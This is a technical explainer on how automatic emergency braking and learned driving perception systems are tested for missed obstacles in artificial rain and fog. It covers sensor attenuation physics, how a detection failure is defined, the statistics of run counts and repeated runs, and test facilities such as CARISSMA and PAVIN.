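# From rain and fog trials to learned driving systems: measuring missed obstacles and judging whether the results transfer

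## How cars detect obstacles, and what rain and fog do to the sensors

Automatic emergency braking is a driver-assistance function that brakes the car when a collision is imminent. Like a self-driving car, it depends on sensors and on software that has learned from examples to find obstacles in the sensor data. Rain and fog make obstacles harder to detect, so researchers, manufacturers and safety bodies test cars in halls and on proving grounds where nozzles produce artificial rain and fog and a dummy stands in for a pedestrian. A run is one approach towards the dummy, or one recording of it, under one set of conditions, and a trial is a planned set of runs.

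Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian dummy in 57 of 60 runs in thick fog (the numbers are invented). The three failures alone are not enough to tell how often this car, or another car with a different learned system, will miss a person on a real road, because they may have different causes. Too little light may have returned from the dummy. Enough light may have returned, but the software may have failed to recognize the dummy as a person. Or the software may have detected the dummy in time, but the car braked too late. How far the result applies to another road, another car or next year's software depends on which of these happened.

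### From the sensor to the brakes

A camera's lens focuses the light that objects reflect or emit onto an image sensor, and a processor turns the raw readings into a picture. The picture holds the detail that separates a pedestrian from a signpost, but distance has to be estimated geometrically, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. Glare, darkness and low contrast degrade the picture.

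A radar sends out radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and receives their echoes. The echo's delay gives the distance to an object, its shift in frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the car, and small differences in the echo received at several antennas give the direction. Radar works as well in the dark as in daylight, but its picture is coarse, so a pedestrian may produce only a handful of points.

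A lidar sweeps infrared laser beams across the scene and times each reflection to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Many car lidars work at a wavelength of 905 nanometres, just beyond what the eye can see. A person far from the car returns fewer points than a person nearby, because the beams spread apart with distance.

In a conventional design, the data then pass through several stages of software. A learned detector turns them into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a confidence score, and drops any whose score is too low. A tracker links the detections from one moment to the next and discards those that appear only briefly. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller applies the brakes. These stages add delay. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres while its tracker waits half a second to confirm an object. In an end-to-end driving system, a single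 trained network maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to steering and braking, sometimes without producing an object list that a tester could read.

Testers can measure at three levels of this chain. At the sensor level, they measure only the returned signal. Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues did this for *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) in the indoor hall of CARISSMA, a vehicle-safety research centre in Ingolstadt. They placed an adult dummy at eight distances between 3 and 44 metres from a stationary car and counted the radar and lidar points that fell on it. An average of one radar point or ten lidar points per frame counted as a detection, without software having to recognise a person.

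A detector-level test feeds sensor data to a learned detector and compares its object list with the known truth. In a vehicle-level test, the whole car drives and the testers record what it does. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019) describes an early example, in which cars with driver assistance were driven through sprayed water and snow, in some runs with salt brine on the windscreen in front of the camera. Performance varied a good deal between cars. A vehicle-level test covers everything that matters to the pedestrian but does little to explain a failure, whereas a count of lidar points is more help in explaining a failure but misses much of what matters to the pedestrian. Detector-level tests may not be possible with an end-to-end system.

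### How fog weakens light

Fog consists of tiny droplets that scatter light out of its path. The extinction coefficient, β, measures how quickly a beam fades: after x metres a fraction e^(−βx) remains. Meteorologists usually express the same property as a distance. Meteorological visibility, V, is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the horizon drops to 5 per cent. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to weather measurement, derives the link between the two. Setting e^(−βV) equal to 0.05 gives βV = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, and so

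V = 3/β.

Scattering removes light on its way from the dummy to the camera and adds airlight, which is stray daylight that droplets along the line of sight send into the lens. The usual model, which goes back to Koschmieder in 1924, combines the two effects as I = J·t + A·(1 − t). Here I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and t = e^(−βd) is the fraction of light that survives the distance d. As t shrinks, everything in the picture becomes closer to the same grey, and contrast falls in proportion to t.

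Lidar light crosses the fog twice, on its way to an obstacle and back, so the fraction that survives the fog is e^(−2βR), where R is the distance to the obstacle and β is the fog's extinction coefficient. The echo also weakens with distance, as it does in clear air.

In fog with a visibility of 20 metres, β is 0.15 per metre. For a dummy 10 metres away, the contrast in the camera image is e^(−1.5), or about 22 per cent, of what it would be in clear air. The light returning to the lidar is e^(−3), or 5 per cent, of its clear-air level. The table gives the same calculation for other distances and for a thinner fog.

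| Distance to target | Camera contrast left, V = 20 m | Lidar light left, V = 20 m | Camera contrast left, V = 50 m | Lidar light left, V = 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 47% | 22% | 74% | 55% |
| 10 m | 22% | 5% | 55% | 30% |
| 20 m | 5% | 0.25% | 30% | 9% |
| 40 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 9% | 0.8% |

Because the loss is exponential, small errors in V matter. Weihmayr and colleagues set their fog to a visibility of 20 metres, but it drifted between 17 and 23. Over that range, the share of lidar light that survives the trip to 10 metres and back rises from about 3 to about 7 per cent. The definition of visibility matters too. Their lidar formula uses 17/V (in decibels per kilometre, with V in kilometres) because it follows an older convention that puts the limit of visibility at 2 per cent contrast. The 5 per cent definition would give 13/V. Using a 5 per cent visibility in the 2 per cent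 formula therefore overstates the fog's density by about 30 per cent.

A camera may be able to detect objects beyond the visibility distance, because the 5 per cent contrast threshold that defines this distance is a convention about human eyes. An ordinary digital image has 256 levels of brightness, and 5 per cent of that range is about 13 levels, which software may be able to use if noise does not swamp them. The camera formula assumes even illumination along the whole path, as in daylight. At night, light from the headlamps must travel out and back, as a lidar's does, and droplets just ahead of the car scatter part of it straight back into the lens.

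Droplets close to a lidar also reflect some of its laser light back to the sensor. When their echo is stronger than the weakened echo from the dummy, the lidar reports a point in mid-air instead of a point on the dummy. In dense fog, a lidar can therefore miss the target and report many points where there is no object. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review of newer radars that also measure height, ranks lidar as the sensor most impaired by fog and smoke and attributes its poor performance to these two effects.

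### Rain, and water on the sensor

Raindrops are far larger and fewer than fog droplets, and the relation between V and β is less dependable in rain. WMO advises more care with visibility values in these conditions. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compiles earlier lidar trials in artificial rain, most of which reported fewer points on the target as the rain grew heavier. In one trial, though, the count partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 millimetres per hour, which the experimenters attributed to a change of nozzles and therefore of drop sizes. In another, the echoes weakened but the number of points hardly changed.

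Water, ice and dirt on the sensor itself can also interfere with detection, and measurements of the air don't capture this. A drop on the lens or windscreen is so close to the camera that it can blur or hide a whole pedestrian. Condensation obscures the image more evenly, mud or ice on a lidar's window blocks the beams, and a film of water on a radar's cover absorbs part of its signal. The severity depends on wipers, heating, airflow and where the sensor sits. Weihmayr and colleagues group such effects with false echoes and changes in how strongly a wet target reflects, as secondary effects that physical models of attenuation usually leave out. Two cars in the same fog may therefore receive quite different signals, even when the hall's instrument measures the same visibility for both.

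### Why radar loses less, and what it still gets wrong

A 77-gigahertz radar wave is about 4 millimetres long, at least a hundred times larger than fog droplets, which measure roughly 1 to 40 micrometres across, so it passes them almost undisturbed. Rain weakens it more. The International Telecommunication Union publishes a power law for this loss, and ITU (2014) applied it to car radar, giving a loss of about 18.8 decibels per kilometre in a very heavy downpour of 50 millimetres per hour. Over the 20-metre round trip to a dummy 10 metres away, the wave loses less than 0.4 decibels, so about 92 per cent of its power remains. By comparison, light loses some 650 decibels per kilometre in fog with 20 metres' visibility.

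The comparison mixes two kinds of weather, and in rain alone radar no longer has the advantage of losing less signal in the air. By the lidar formula that Weihmayr and colleagues used, the same downpour weakens laser light by about 15 decibels per kilometre, slightly less than it weakens radar. If lidar still performs worse than radar in rain, the more likely reasons are echoes from individual drops and water on the sensor's window.

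Even in clear air, radar detects pedestrians at shorter range than cars. ITU's calculations assumed that a pedestrian has about one thirtieth of the reflecting area of a car. Since the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, a radar that can just detect a car at 100 metres in clear air can detect a pedestrian only out to about 42 metres. Heavy rain of 50 millimetres per hour moderately reduces the calculated range, from 100 to 83 metres for the car and, with a stronger transmitter, from 60 to 53 metres for the pedestrian.

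Radar can also show a ghost target where nothing stands if its radio waves bounce off a wall or a guard rail on the way, and a hall has many reflecting surfaces. Rain adds clutter too. At 98 millimetres per hour, Weihmayr and colleagues recorded more radar points than they expected at distances up to 15 metres, although rain weakens the signal only slightly over so short a path. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) gives a loss of about 30 decibels per kilometre at that rate, or less than 1 decibel there and back. Extra points near a dummy can make the radar's detection look better than it was.

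Simulated tests seldom model how weather degrades radar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) leaves its simulated radar unaffected by rain and fog because there are no validated models of how radar degrades. This is defensible for fog, but rain and a wet radar cover do degrade radar, so part of radar's good result comes from the assumption that they don't.

### A lost signal or a failure of the software

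A miss is a run in which the car has not detected the target by the distance at which it must begin to act. A miss is signal-limited if the sensor data no longer contain enough of the target for any software to find it. It is software-limited if the data do contain enough of the target but the trained software still fails to detect it, often because its training data included few similar images. Both kinds can occur when nothing is broken, so Possenti and colleagues assign weather effects to ISO 21448, the safety standard for systems that work as built but not well enough, rather than to ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions.

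In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) show how large the software's share can be. They rendered 666 short scenes in a driving simulator, each in clear air and in three densities of fog, and trained a standard camera detector on the clear images. It found 62 per cent of the labelled vehicles in clear air, but only 25 per cent in the densest fog, where visibility was about 50 metres. When they trained the same type of detector on foggy images, it found 59 per cent in the same dense-fog test images, so roughly nine tenths of the loss was software-limited. Applying a classical haze-removal filter to the foggy images before giving them to the detector trained on clear images recovered only part of the loss.

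The nine-tenths figure is probably too high for real fog, because the simulated fog follows the smooth formula given above in both training and testing, whereas real fog drifts in patches and wets the lens. The scenes also contain no labelled pedestrians. But the clear-trained detector did fail, and anyone who tested only that detector in a hall trial would have recorded its failure as an effect of fog.

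To tell whether software or a lost signal caused a miss in a trial, testers need to keep the raw sensor data from every run. If a second detector, or a person looking at the recording, finds the dummy in time, the signal was there and the miss was software-limited. If nobody finds it, the signal may be gone, or a better detector may still extract it, so the classification can change as software improves. The cause is clearer in extreme conditions, because lidar software has little to recover when only 0.0006 per cent of the laser light is left.

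What we can conclude from the three failures in the invented trial depends on whether they were signal-limited or software-limited. If they were signal-limited, other software using the same sensors in the same fog would very likely fail in those runs too. If they were software-limited, retraining might fix all three, but it might also cause new failures in the 57 runs where the car stopped.

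## Defining a detection failure and choosing the number of runs

The invented fog trial ended with three misses in 60 runs, which suggests a miss rate of 5 per cent. That figure depends on how the testers define a miss and how many runs they make. If they had required the car to detect the dummy ten metres earlier, the same 60 recordings might have contained 15 misses. Even with the definition settled, three misses in 60 runs are compatible with a true miss rate from about 1 to 14 per cent. Testers should write down the definition and the number of runs before the first run, because anyone who chooses them after seeing the recordings can pick those that give the car a better result.

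### How early the car must detect the target

After the sensors first pick up a dummy, the car keeps its speed v for a short delay t, while the tracker confirms the object and the brakes build up pressure. In that time it covers v·t. It then slows at a steady rate a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so the braking takes v²/(2a). The required detection distance is the sum of the two parts:

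d = v·t + v²/(2a).

The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a plausible value for a wet road. The last column shows the contrast remaining for a camera at that distance in fog with a visibility of 50 metres, calculated using the fog formula from the previous section.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Required detection distance | Camera contrast left, V = 50 m |
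|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 6 m | 10 m | 55% |
| 50 km/h | 7 m | 16 m | 23 m | 25% |
| 80 km/h | 11 m | 41 m | 52 m | 4% |
| 100 km/h | 14 m | 64 m | 78 m | 0.9% |
| 130 km/h | 18 m | 109 m | 127 m | 0.05% |

A pass at 30 km/h therefore shows only that the car can detect the dummy from 10 metres, which is little evidence of how it would perform at motorway speed. At 100 km/h the car must detect the dummy from 78 metres, through nearly eight times as much fog, and the dummy covers about a sixtieth as many pixels as it does at 10 metres. Fog with a visibility of about 157 metres reduces contrast over 78 metres as much as fog with a visibility of 20 metres does over 10 metres, but the dummy's image is still smaller at the longer distance.

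The assumed delay and braking matter most at high speed. At 100 km/h, another half second of delay adds 14 metres, and braking at 5 instead of 6 metres per second squared adds 13. At 30 km/h, the same changes add about 4 metres and 1 metre. If the target is moving away along the road, v is the difference between the two speeds, so a car at 100 km/h behind one at a steady 60 km/h needs only 16 metres. A pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van when the car is already closer than d. Braking could not prevent that collision even with perfect detection, so testers measuring how fog affects detection should keep such runs out of the miss rate.

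The required detection distance also depends on whether the car must stop completely to pass. UN Regulation 152 sets international minimum requirements for automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, and *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, a consultation draft from the Australian Department of Infrastructure, reproduces its text. In the pedestrian test, a passenger car travelling at up to 40 km/h must avoid the dummy, but one travelling at 60 km/h may hit it at up to 35 km/h. With the delay and braking assumed above, a car travelling at 60 km/h must detect the dummy at 31 metres to stop in time, but at only 24 metres to slow to 35 km/h. A detection at 27 metres would therefore count as a miss only if the test required a full stop.

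### Frames, distance bands, runs and collisions

A learned detector produces a new object list many times a second. The simplest measure is the share of those lists that contain the target. This per-frame rate helps developers compare versions of a detector, but a safe car and a dangerous one can have the same rate.

Two hypothetical cars approach a standing dummy at a steady 50 km/h, with recording from 60 metres out. Car A first detects the dummy at 40 metres and keeps detecting it from then on. Car B detects it from the start, loses it at 25 metres and finds it again at 5. At a steady speed the frames are evenly spaced along the road, so each car detects the dummy in two thirds of its frames. However, Car A detects the dummy well before the required 23 metres, while Car B loses it just before that point, where it must act.

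Calculating detection rates for separate distance bands would show the difference. With 10-metre bands, car A scores 100 per cent in every band within 40 metres, while car B scores zero between 10 and 20 metres. The bands have to be narrow around the required distance. A single band from 0 to 50 metres would give car A 80 per cent and car B 60 per cent, making car B look only somewhat worse.

A per-run measure counts each approach as either a miss or a detection. A run could count as a detection if the target is in the object list at distance d and in at least nine of the next ten lists. At 25 lists a second, those ten lists take up most of the half-second delay, so the rule does not add the tracker's confirmation time twice. Under this rule, car A passes and car B fails. A run in which the car detected the dummy one metre too late counts the same as a run in which it never detected it, so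 testers should also record the distance of first lasting detection.

When the car provides no object list, as with some end-to-end driving systems, testers can measure only what the car does. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, gives a precise way to time the start of braking. Laboratories find the first moment at which the car decelerates at more than 3 m/s², then go back to the point where the deceleration first passed 1 m/s². Position data then give the distance left when braking began. At 50 km/h on the assumed wet road, the car cannot stop in time if that distance is under 16 metres.

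The measure most relevant to the pedestrian's safety is whether the car avoids the collision and, if not, how fast it hits. Euro NCAP scores this result in bands of impact speed. When a car approaches a stationary motorcycle target at 60 km/h, avoiding the collision earns the full score, an impact at up to 10 km/h earns three quarters, and an impact above 30 km/h earns nothing. The bands preserve some information about impact speed that a count of collisions would lose.

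Neither set of rules gives a miss rate in fog. Laboratories carry out the Euro NCAP tests on a dry track with visibility above one kilometre, and manufacturers cover rain and fog with data from public roads. The impact-speed limits in Regulation 152 do not apply in heavy rain or dense fog, although the system must not simply switch itself off in those conditions. Researchers running a trial in fog can use the same measures, but have to set their own test conditions and limits.

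Those limits include a rule for discarding runs. A Euro NCAP run is valid only if, among other things, until the car intervenes, its speed is between the test speed and 1 km/h above it and, on a straight approach, the car stays within 5 centimetres of its planned path. A fog trial needs a comparable limit on visibility, and testers must apply it to every run. If they check the fog only after a miss, and discard the run if the fog was too thick, they will remove misses but keep equally foggy runs in which the car succeeded.

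### How IDIADA and Euro NCAP measured a camera and a radar

IDIADA, a Spanish vehicle-testing company, worked with Euro NCAP on a 2026 study that measures detection separately from braking. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues fitted a saloon car with one production camera and one production radar, each with its own detection software. They wanted to measure how much each robustness layer affected the sensors. These layers are variations on a standard test, such as darkness, a target car turned at an angle, or other objects nearby.

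Robots drove the car along set paths. Satellite positioning with correction signals, combined with motion sensors, gave the distance between car and target to within 2 centimetres. Each time a sensor produced output, the researchers calculated the target's true position and found the nearest reported object. They discarded that object as a false match if its error exceeded both 5 metres and 15 per cent of the true distance. The permitted error was therefore 5 metres for a target 20 metres away and 15 metres for one 100 metres away. They chose both limits by trying values out on the data.

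The tolerance is loose at short range. An object reported 5 metres to one side of the target would count as a detection, even though it would be in the next lane, where the car has no reason to brake for it. The open track had little else that could be mistaken for the target. In a hall, reflections from the walls or heavy spray could count as detections under the same rule, so a trial with a dummy 10 or 20 metres away needs a tighter tolerance, especially sideways.

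The detection rate was the number of moments with a match divided by the number of moments at which the sensor produced any output. The researchers calculated it in 10-metre bands out to 150 metres, then in 50-metre bands for the overall comparison. Counting only moments with output would be misleading in fog, because when a blocked sensor stops sending data, those moments are left out and its detection rate can stay high. A weather trial should count moments without sensor output as failures to detect.

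The camera detected the target much less often at night and judged its distance and speed along the road less accurately. Darkness barely affected the radar. Turning the target car at an angle reduced the camera's detection rate at distances of 100 to 150 metres and increased the radar's sideways error. When the target car crossed from the side, both sensors usually failed to detect it soon enough even under standard conditions, because they pointed mainly forwards. Those tests couldn't show the effect of the variations, because performance was already too poor to fall much further. A fog trial should therefore begin in clear air to check that the car can pass without fog.

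Perez and colleagues found this contrast between camera and radar by testing one model of each on one proving ground, with only cars as targets and no rain or fog. Fog impairs a camera differently from darkness, so the result does not predict how much worse a camera would perform in fog. The researchers also warn against applying their findings to whole cars, which usually combine several sensors.

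### False alarms and needless braking

A detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would never miss one. Lowering the confidence score required to list an object reduces misses but increases false detections, so the miss rate alone doesn't show whether one detector is better than another or just has a lower threshold. Perez and colleagues kept only the reported object nearest to the target, so false objects elsewhere did not affect their detection rate.

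A trial therefore needs runs without a target, in the same fog and with the same software settings. It also needs runs in which the dummy stands safely beside the car's path. Testers should record both false detections and needless braking, because a tracker may discard a false object before the car reacts to it.

Short runs can reveal needless braking only if it is very frequent. Suppose a car makes 100 runs of 200 metres without a target and never brakes needlessly. By the arithmetic explained below, those 20 kilometres support only the claim that needless braking happens less often than about once in 7 kilometres. Supporting a claim of less than once in 10,000 kilometres would take some 30,000 kilometres without a single case, a distance only road driving can supply.

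Regulation 152 requires manufacturers to minimise false reactions and to demonstrate this in an assessment of the system's design, separate from the test runs. Euro NCAP asks for a dossier on false alarms when a car cuts its speed by more than 35 km/h in a test at 40 km/h or above, and may check with scenarios in which the car should not brake. UNECE, the UN commission that administers the vehicle regulations, discusses advanced emergency braking systems (AEBS) in *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). It reports that France told a UN working party that the French market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports after a fatal crash in Paris and media coverage of false braking. A rate cannot be calculated from these reports without the number of kilometres driven. The working party has since approved a proposal by Germany and Japan for a group to revise Regulation 152, listed in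 UNECE's *AEBS* (2026).

### How many runs support a claim

Suppose a car's true miss rate is q, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of no miss in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher miss rate would have produced at least one miss in more than 95 per cent of such trials. For three clean runs the bound is 63 per cent. Three passes in a row are thus compatible with a car that misses more than half the time. With ten clean runs the bound is 26 per cent, and with 20 it is 14. To support "below 5 per cent" takes 59 clean runs, and "below 1 per cent" takes 299. For more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. (The 3 is ln 20 again, as in the visibility formula, because both definitions use 5 per cent.)

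When some runs end in a miss, the confidence interval also has a lower limit above zero. With two misses in 20 runs, the observed rate is 10 per cent and the exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. If the true rate were 1.2 per cent, two or more misses would occur in only 2.5 per cent of such trials, and if it were 31.7 per cent, two or fewer would be equally rare. A car with 2 misses in 20 runs and another with 5 in 20 might well have the same true miss rate.

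Requiring 59 runs without a miss can also fail a good car. A car that misses 1 per cent of the time, a fifth of the 5 per cent limit, completes 59 runs without a miss in only 55 per cent of trials. A longer trial can allow for this. If testers make 93 runs and accept at most one miss, a pass still supports "below 5 per cent", and the same car passes 76 per cent of the time. With 124 runs and at most two misses, it passes 87 per cent of the time. Testers must choose one of these plans beforehand. If they start with 59 runs and extend the trial whenever a miss occurs, a poor car gets several chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly accepting it rises above 5 per cent.

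Recording the distance of first detection can make a small trial more informative. If 20 runs at 50 km/h all produced a first detection between 28 and 34 metres, the car had a margin of at least 5 metres over the required 23 in every run, which pass/fail results alone would not show. Extrapolating from that spread to rare misses assumes that a miss is an unusually late detection. This may not hold for software-limited misses, because a detector could recognise most dummies at 30 metres but never recognise one in a particular posture.

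### What a second chance does to the result

Test programmes often let a car repeat a failed run, as the German motoring club ADAC did in its rain and fog trial. Under a best-of-three rule, a car passes if it succeeds in at least two of three runs. If p is the chance of success in one run, the chance of passing is p²(3 − 2p). A car that misses the obstacle in 30 per cent of runs has p = 0.7 and passes the test about 78 per cent of the time.

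Regulation 152 contains a slightly different form of this rule. Testers carry out two runs at each combination of speed and load. If one fails, they may repeat it once, and the car passes with two successes. Euro NCAP's rule is more lenient because a car that succeeds on its first run needs no further runs. If the first run fails, the manufacturer may pay for two more, and the car must pass both. The car that misses 30 per cent of the time passes under this rule 85 per cent of the time.

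Regulation 152 also limits failed runs to 10 per cent of all runs in the pedestrian tests, which changes the outcome a great deal. Three speeds and two loads make six combinations, with two runs each, so only one of the 12 runs may fail. The table gives the chance of passing for a car with the same miss rate at every speed and load, assuming the runs are independent.

| True miss rate | Three successes in three runs | Best of three | Euro NCAP's repeat rule | All pedestrian tests in Regulation 152 |
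|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 97% | 98% | 62% |
| 20% | 51% | 90% | 93% | 23% |
| 30% | 34% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| 40% | 22% | 65% | 74% | 1% |

The limit on total failures is thus the main reason poor cars are rejected. According to UNECE, when the working party first discussed an early version of the paragraph, the carmakers' organisation OICA supported a statistical approach based on failed tests, but the working party removed it from the amendment it was then adopting and postponed the decision. The later text also requires the manufacturer and the testing body to jointly analyse the cause of every failed run. Repeating a run without this analysis means treating the first miss as bad luck, when it may be the only example in the trial of a posture or background that the detector cannot handle.

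Repeat runs do not harm an estimate of the miss rate if the testers publish the result of every run. If they publish only "passed", the reader must allow for one miss in three runs, which raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 63 to 86 per cent.

### Why 100 runs may count as 27

All the calculations above treat runs as independent, but runs in a hall seldom are. A drop that settles on the windscreen in one run may still be there in the next. The dummy's clothes stay wet all afternoon, and a nozzle that clogs in the morning changes the fog for the rest of the day. A learned detector that receives nearly the same images will also usually give nearly the same answer. If it fails to recognise one dummy in a dark coat against a grey wall, ten repeats may produce ten misses that together provide little more evidence than the first.

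Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if runs in the same group, say on the same day with the same dummy, are no more alike than runs in different groups, and 1 if every run in a group has the same outcome. For groups of m runs, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. With 100 runs in ten groups of ten and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 100 runs are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. If none of the 100 runs had a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 10 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if the runs were independent. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 5 per cent would take about 220 runs without a miss, in 22 groups of ten.

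Adding repeats within the same ten groups helps little, because with ρ = 0.3 ten groups can never count as more than 33 independent runs. If the testers instead spread the original 100 runs over 50 groups of two, the runs count as 77. It takes time to change the dummy, its clothing and its position and to clean the sensors between runs, but a trial with fewer runs and more of these changes may be more informative.

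Testers can estimate ρ from the results if there are enough groups and some misses. Suppose three of the ten groups contain 5, 4 and 1 misses and the other seven contain none. Independent runs with the same overall miss rate of 10 per cent would give the counts a variance of 0.9. The actual variance is about 3.6, four times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.33. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten groups. If a trial has no misses, testers can't estimate ρ from it and have to assume a value and state it.

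The correction is largest when individual frames are counted. At 25 frames a second, a 60-metre approach at 50 km/h gives about 108 frames, and 60 such runs give about 6,500. If ρ within a run is 0.8, the 108 frames from one run are worth little more than one independent observation. A confidence interval that treated all 6,500 frames as independent trials would be far too narrow.

No such formula helps if every run used the same car, hall and software version, because the results then contain no information about how much the miss rate varies between cars, halls or versions. The interval describes only that combination, even if there are thousands of runs.

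### Spreading runs over different densities of fog

If all 60 runs use a visibility of 20 metres, they measure the miss rate at only one fog density. Fog on roads varies in density, so testers need a miss rate for each density before they can weight the results by how often each occurs. They can estimate these rates by dividing the runs among several visibilities and fitting a curve of miss rate against visibility.

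The usual choice is a logistic curve, which keeps the miss rate q between 0 and 1. In one convenient form,

q/(1 − q) = (V₅₀/V)ᵏ.

Here V is the visibility, V₅₀ is the visibility at which the car misses half the time, and k sets how steeply misses fall as the fog thins. Fitting finds the values of V₅₀ and k that make the observed misses most probable. The table is an invented example with 12 runs at each of five visibilities, for which the fit gives V₅₀ ≈ 30 metres and k ≈ 4.5.

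| Visibility | Misses in 12 runs | Fitted miss rate | Approximate 95% interval for the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 | 85% | 62–96% |
| 30 m | 6 | 49% | 30–68% |
| 45 m | 2 | 13% | 5–33% |
| 70 m | 0 | 2% | 0.3–14% |
| 100 m | 0 | 0.4% | under 0.1–7% |

Taken alone, 12 clean runs at 100 metres would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent, by the same two-sided standard. The curve lowers this limit to 7 per cent because it also uses the runs in thicker fog. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that misses decline smoothly as the formula describes. Like the simpler calculations, the intervals assume that the runs are independent.

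Testers can find the range in which the miss rate changes with a short pilot, starting in clear air and halving the visibility until misses appear. Runs in that range estimate the curve most precisely, since runs at visibilities where detection nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails add little information. Testers should randomize the order of the visibilities, because otherwise a lens that gets dirtier during the day will look like an effect of fog. They should also fit the curve using the visibility measured during each run, because fog can drift, as it did in Weihmayr and colleagues' hall. Using the set value makes the fitted curve flatter than the true one.

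Each speed needs its own curve because the required detection distance changes with speed. To compare speeds, testers can plot misses against 3d/V, where d is the required detection distance and V is the visibility. This ratio measures how much fog lies between the car and the target when the car must act. If the curves for two speeds still differ, a likely reason is that a target farther away appears smaller in the camera image or returns fewer lidar points.

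The curve is least certain in light fog, where most foggy driving may take place. At a visibility of 200 metres, the invented curve predicts a miss rate of 0.02 per cent. Suppose the detector also misses one dummy in a hundred in any weather because of the dummy's clothing or posture. The true miss rate in light fog would then be fifty times the prediction. The trial would probably not reveal this, because even with both causes at work, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that all 24 runs at 70 and 100 metres succeeded. Testers can add a constant miss rate to the formula for such failures, but estimating it requires many runs in clear air and light fog, using varied dummies.

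## Producing rain and fog, and measuring what was produced

To fit a curve of miss rate against visibility or rainfall intensity, testers need to know the conditions around the car in each run, and the number on the control panel is an unreliable measure of them. If the panel shows 50 millimetres per hour but only 31 reach the ground, testers who rely on it will attribute the misses to much heavier rain than fell.

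### How halls and outdoor rigs make rain and fog

Rain facilities pump water through nozzles or sprinklers above or beside the track. To make heavier rain, operators pump more water, open more nozzles or switch to another type. Some simulators build up the rain in layers. Xia and colleagues mention one in their review of earlier work, with a range of 12 to 120 mm/h. All these methods can change the drops as well as the amount of water. Higher pressure in the same nozzle usually produces finer drops, and a wider nozzle produces coarser ones.

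To make fog, operators force water through much finer nozzles, which break it into droplets small enough to hang in the air. They can hold the fog at one density or let it clear. For the dataset described in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025) filled CARISSMA's indoor hall with fog until visibility fell to about 8 metres, then recorded for about ten minutes while it rose to 100 metres. They did this once for each of ten target distances from 5 to 50 metres and collected 29,404 images in total. Because each distance had only one filling, the effect of distance is hard to separate from differences between fillings.

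The table compares three of the main facilities. PAVIN, in Clermont-Ferrand, belongs to the French public agency Cerema, and Jtown belongs to the Japan Automobile Research Institute.

| Facility | Space | Rain settings | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoor track | Rain over 28 to 112 m, exposed to wind | 10, 25 and 50 mm/h | None |
| CARISSMA, indoor hall | Rain over 50 m | Up to about 104 mm/h | Visibility from about 8 m |
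| PAVIN | 30 m long, 5.5 m wide, 2.2 m high | 10 to 180 mm/h | Visibility from 10 to 1,000 m |
| Jtown | Artificial sunlight and street lighting | 30, 50 and 80 mm/h | Yes |

ROADVIEW, a European research project on automated driving in harsh weather, used both CARISSMA and PAVIN because PAVIN can produce heavier rain and CARISSMA can produce it over a longer distance. A facility's length limits the driving speeds it can represent. With the delay and braking assumed in the previous section, a car at 60 km/h must detect a pedestrian from 31 metres away, which is more than the length of PAVIN. Newer sites are longer, such as the outdoor rain plant at St. Valentin in Austria. It is 100 metres long and has produced rain of 10 to 100 mm/h since 2022, according to Campbell Scientific, which supplied its weather instruments.

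CARISSMA's outdoor track has only 20 sprinklers, so heavier rain covers a shorter stretch: 112 metres at 10 mm/h, 56 metres at 25 mm/h and 28 metres at 50 mm/h, according to ROADVIEW's *Test Sites*. ROADVIEW's *Rain Validation* gives the flow of a rotating sprinkler as 6.88 litres a minute over a half-circle with a radius of 9 metres, an area of about 127 square metres. Since one litre of water on one square metre makes a layer 1 millimetre deep, this flow would produce about 3.2 mm/h if spread evenly. Reaching 10 mm/h therefore takes about three overlapping sprinklers, and the rain is heavier where more of them overlap.

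### What the instruments record

The simplest way to measure rain is to collect it. ROADVIEW's testers collected water for 30 minutes at each point, weighed it and divided its volume by the container's area. A tipping-bucket gauge automates this by counting how often a small bucket fills and empties. ACTRIS's *Weather Station in CCRES*, guidance from a European network for atmospheric research, says that such gauges respond slowly in weak rain but may be more accurate than a disdrometer in strong rain. Neither method can track changes during a run, since a 60-metre approach at 50 km/h takes about four seconds.

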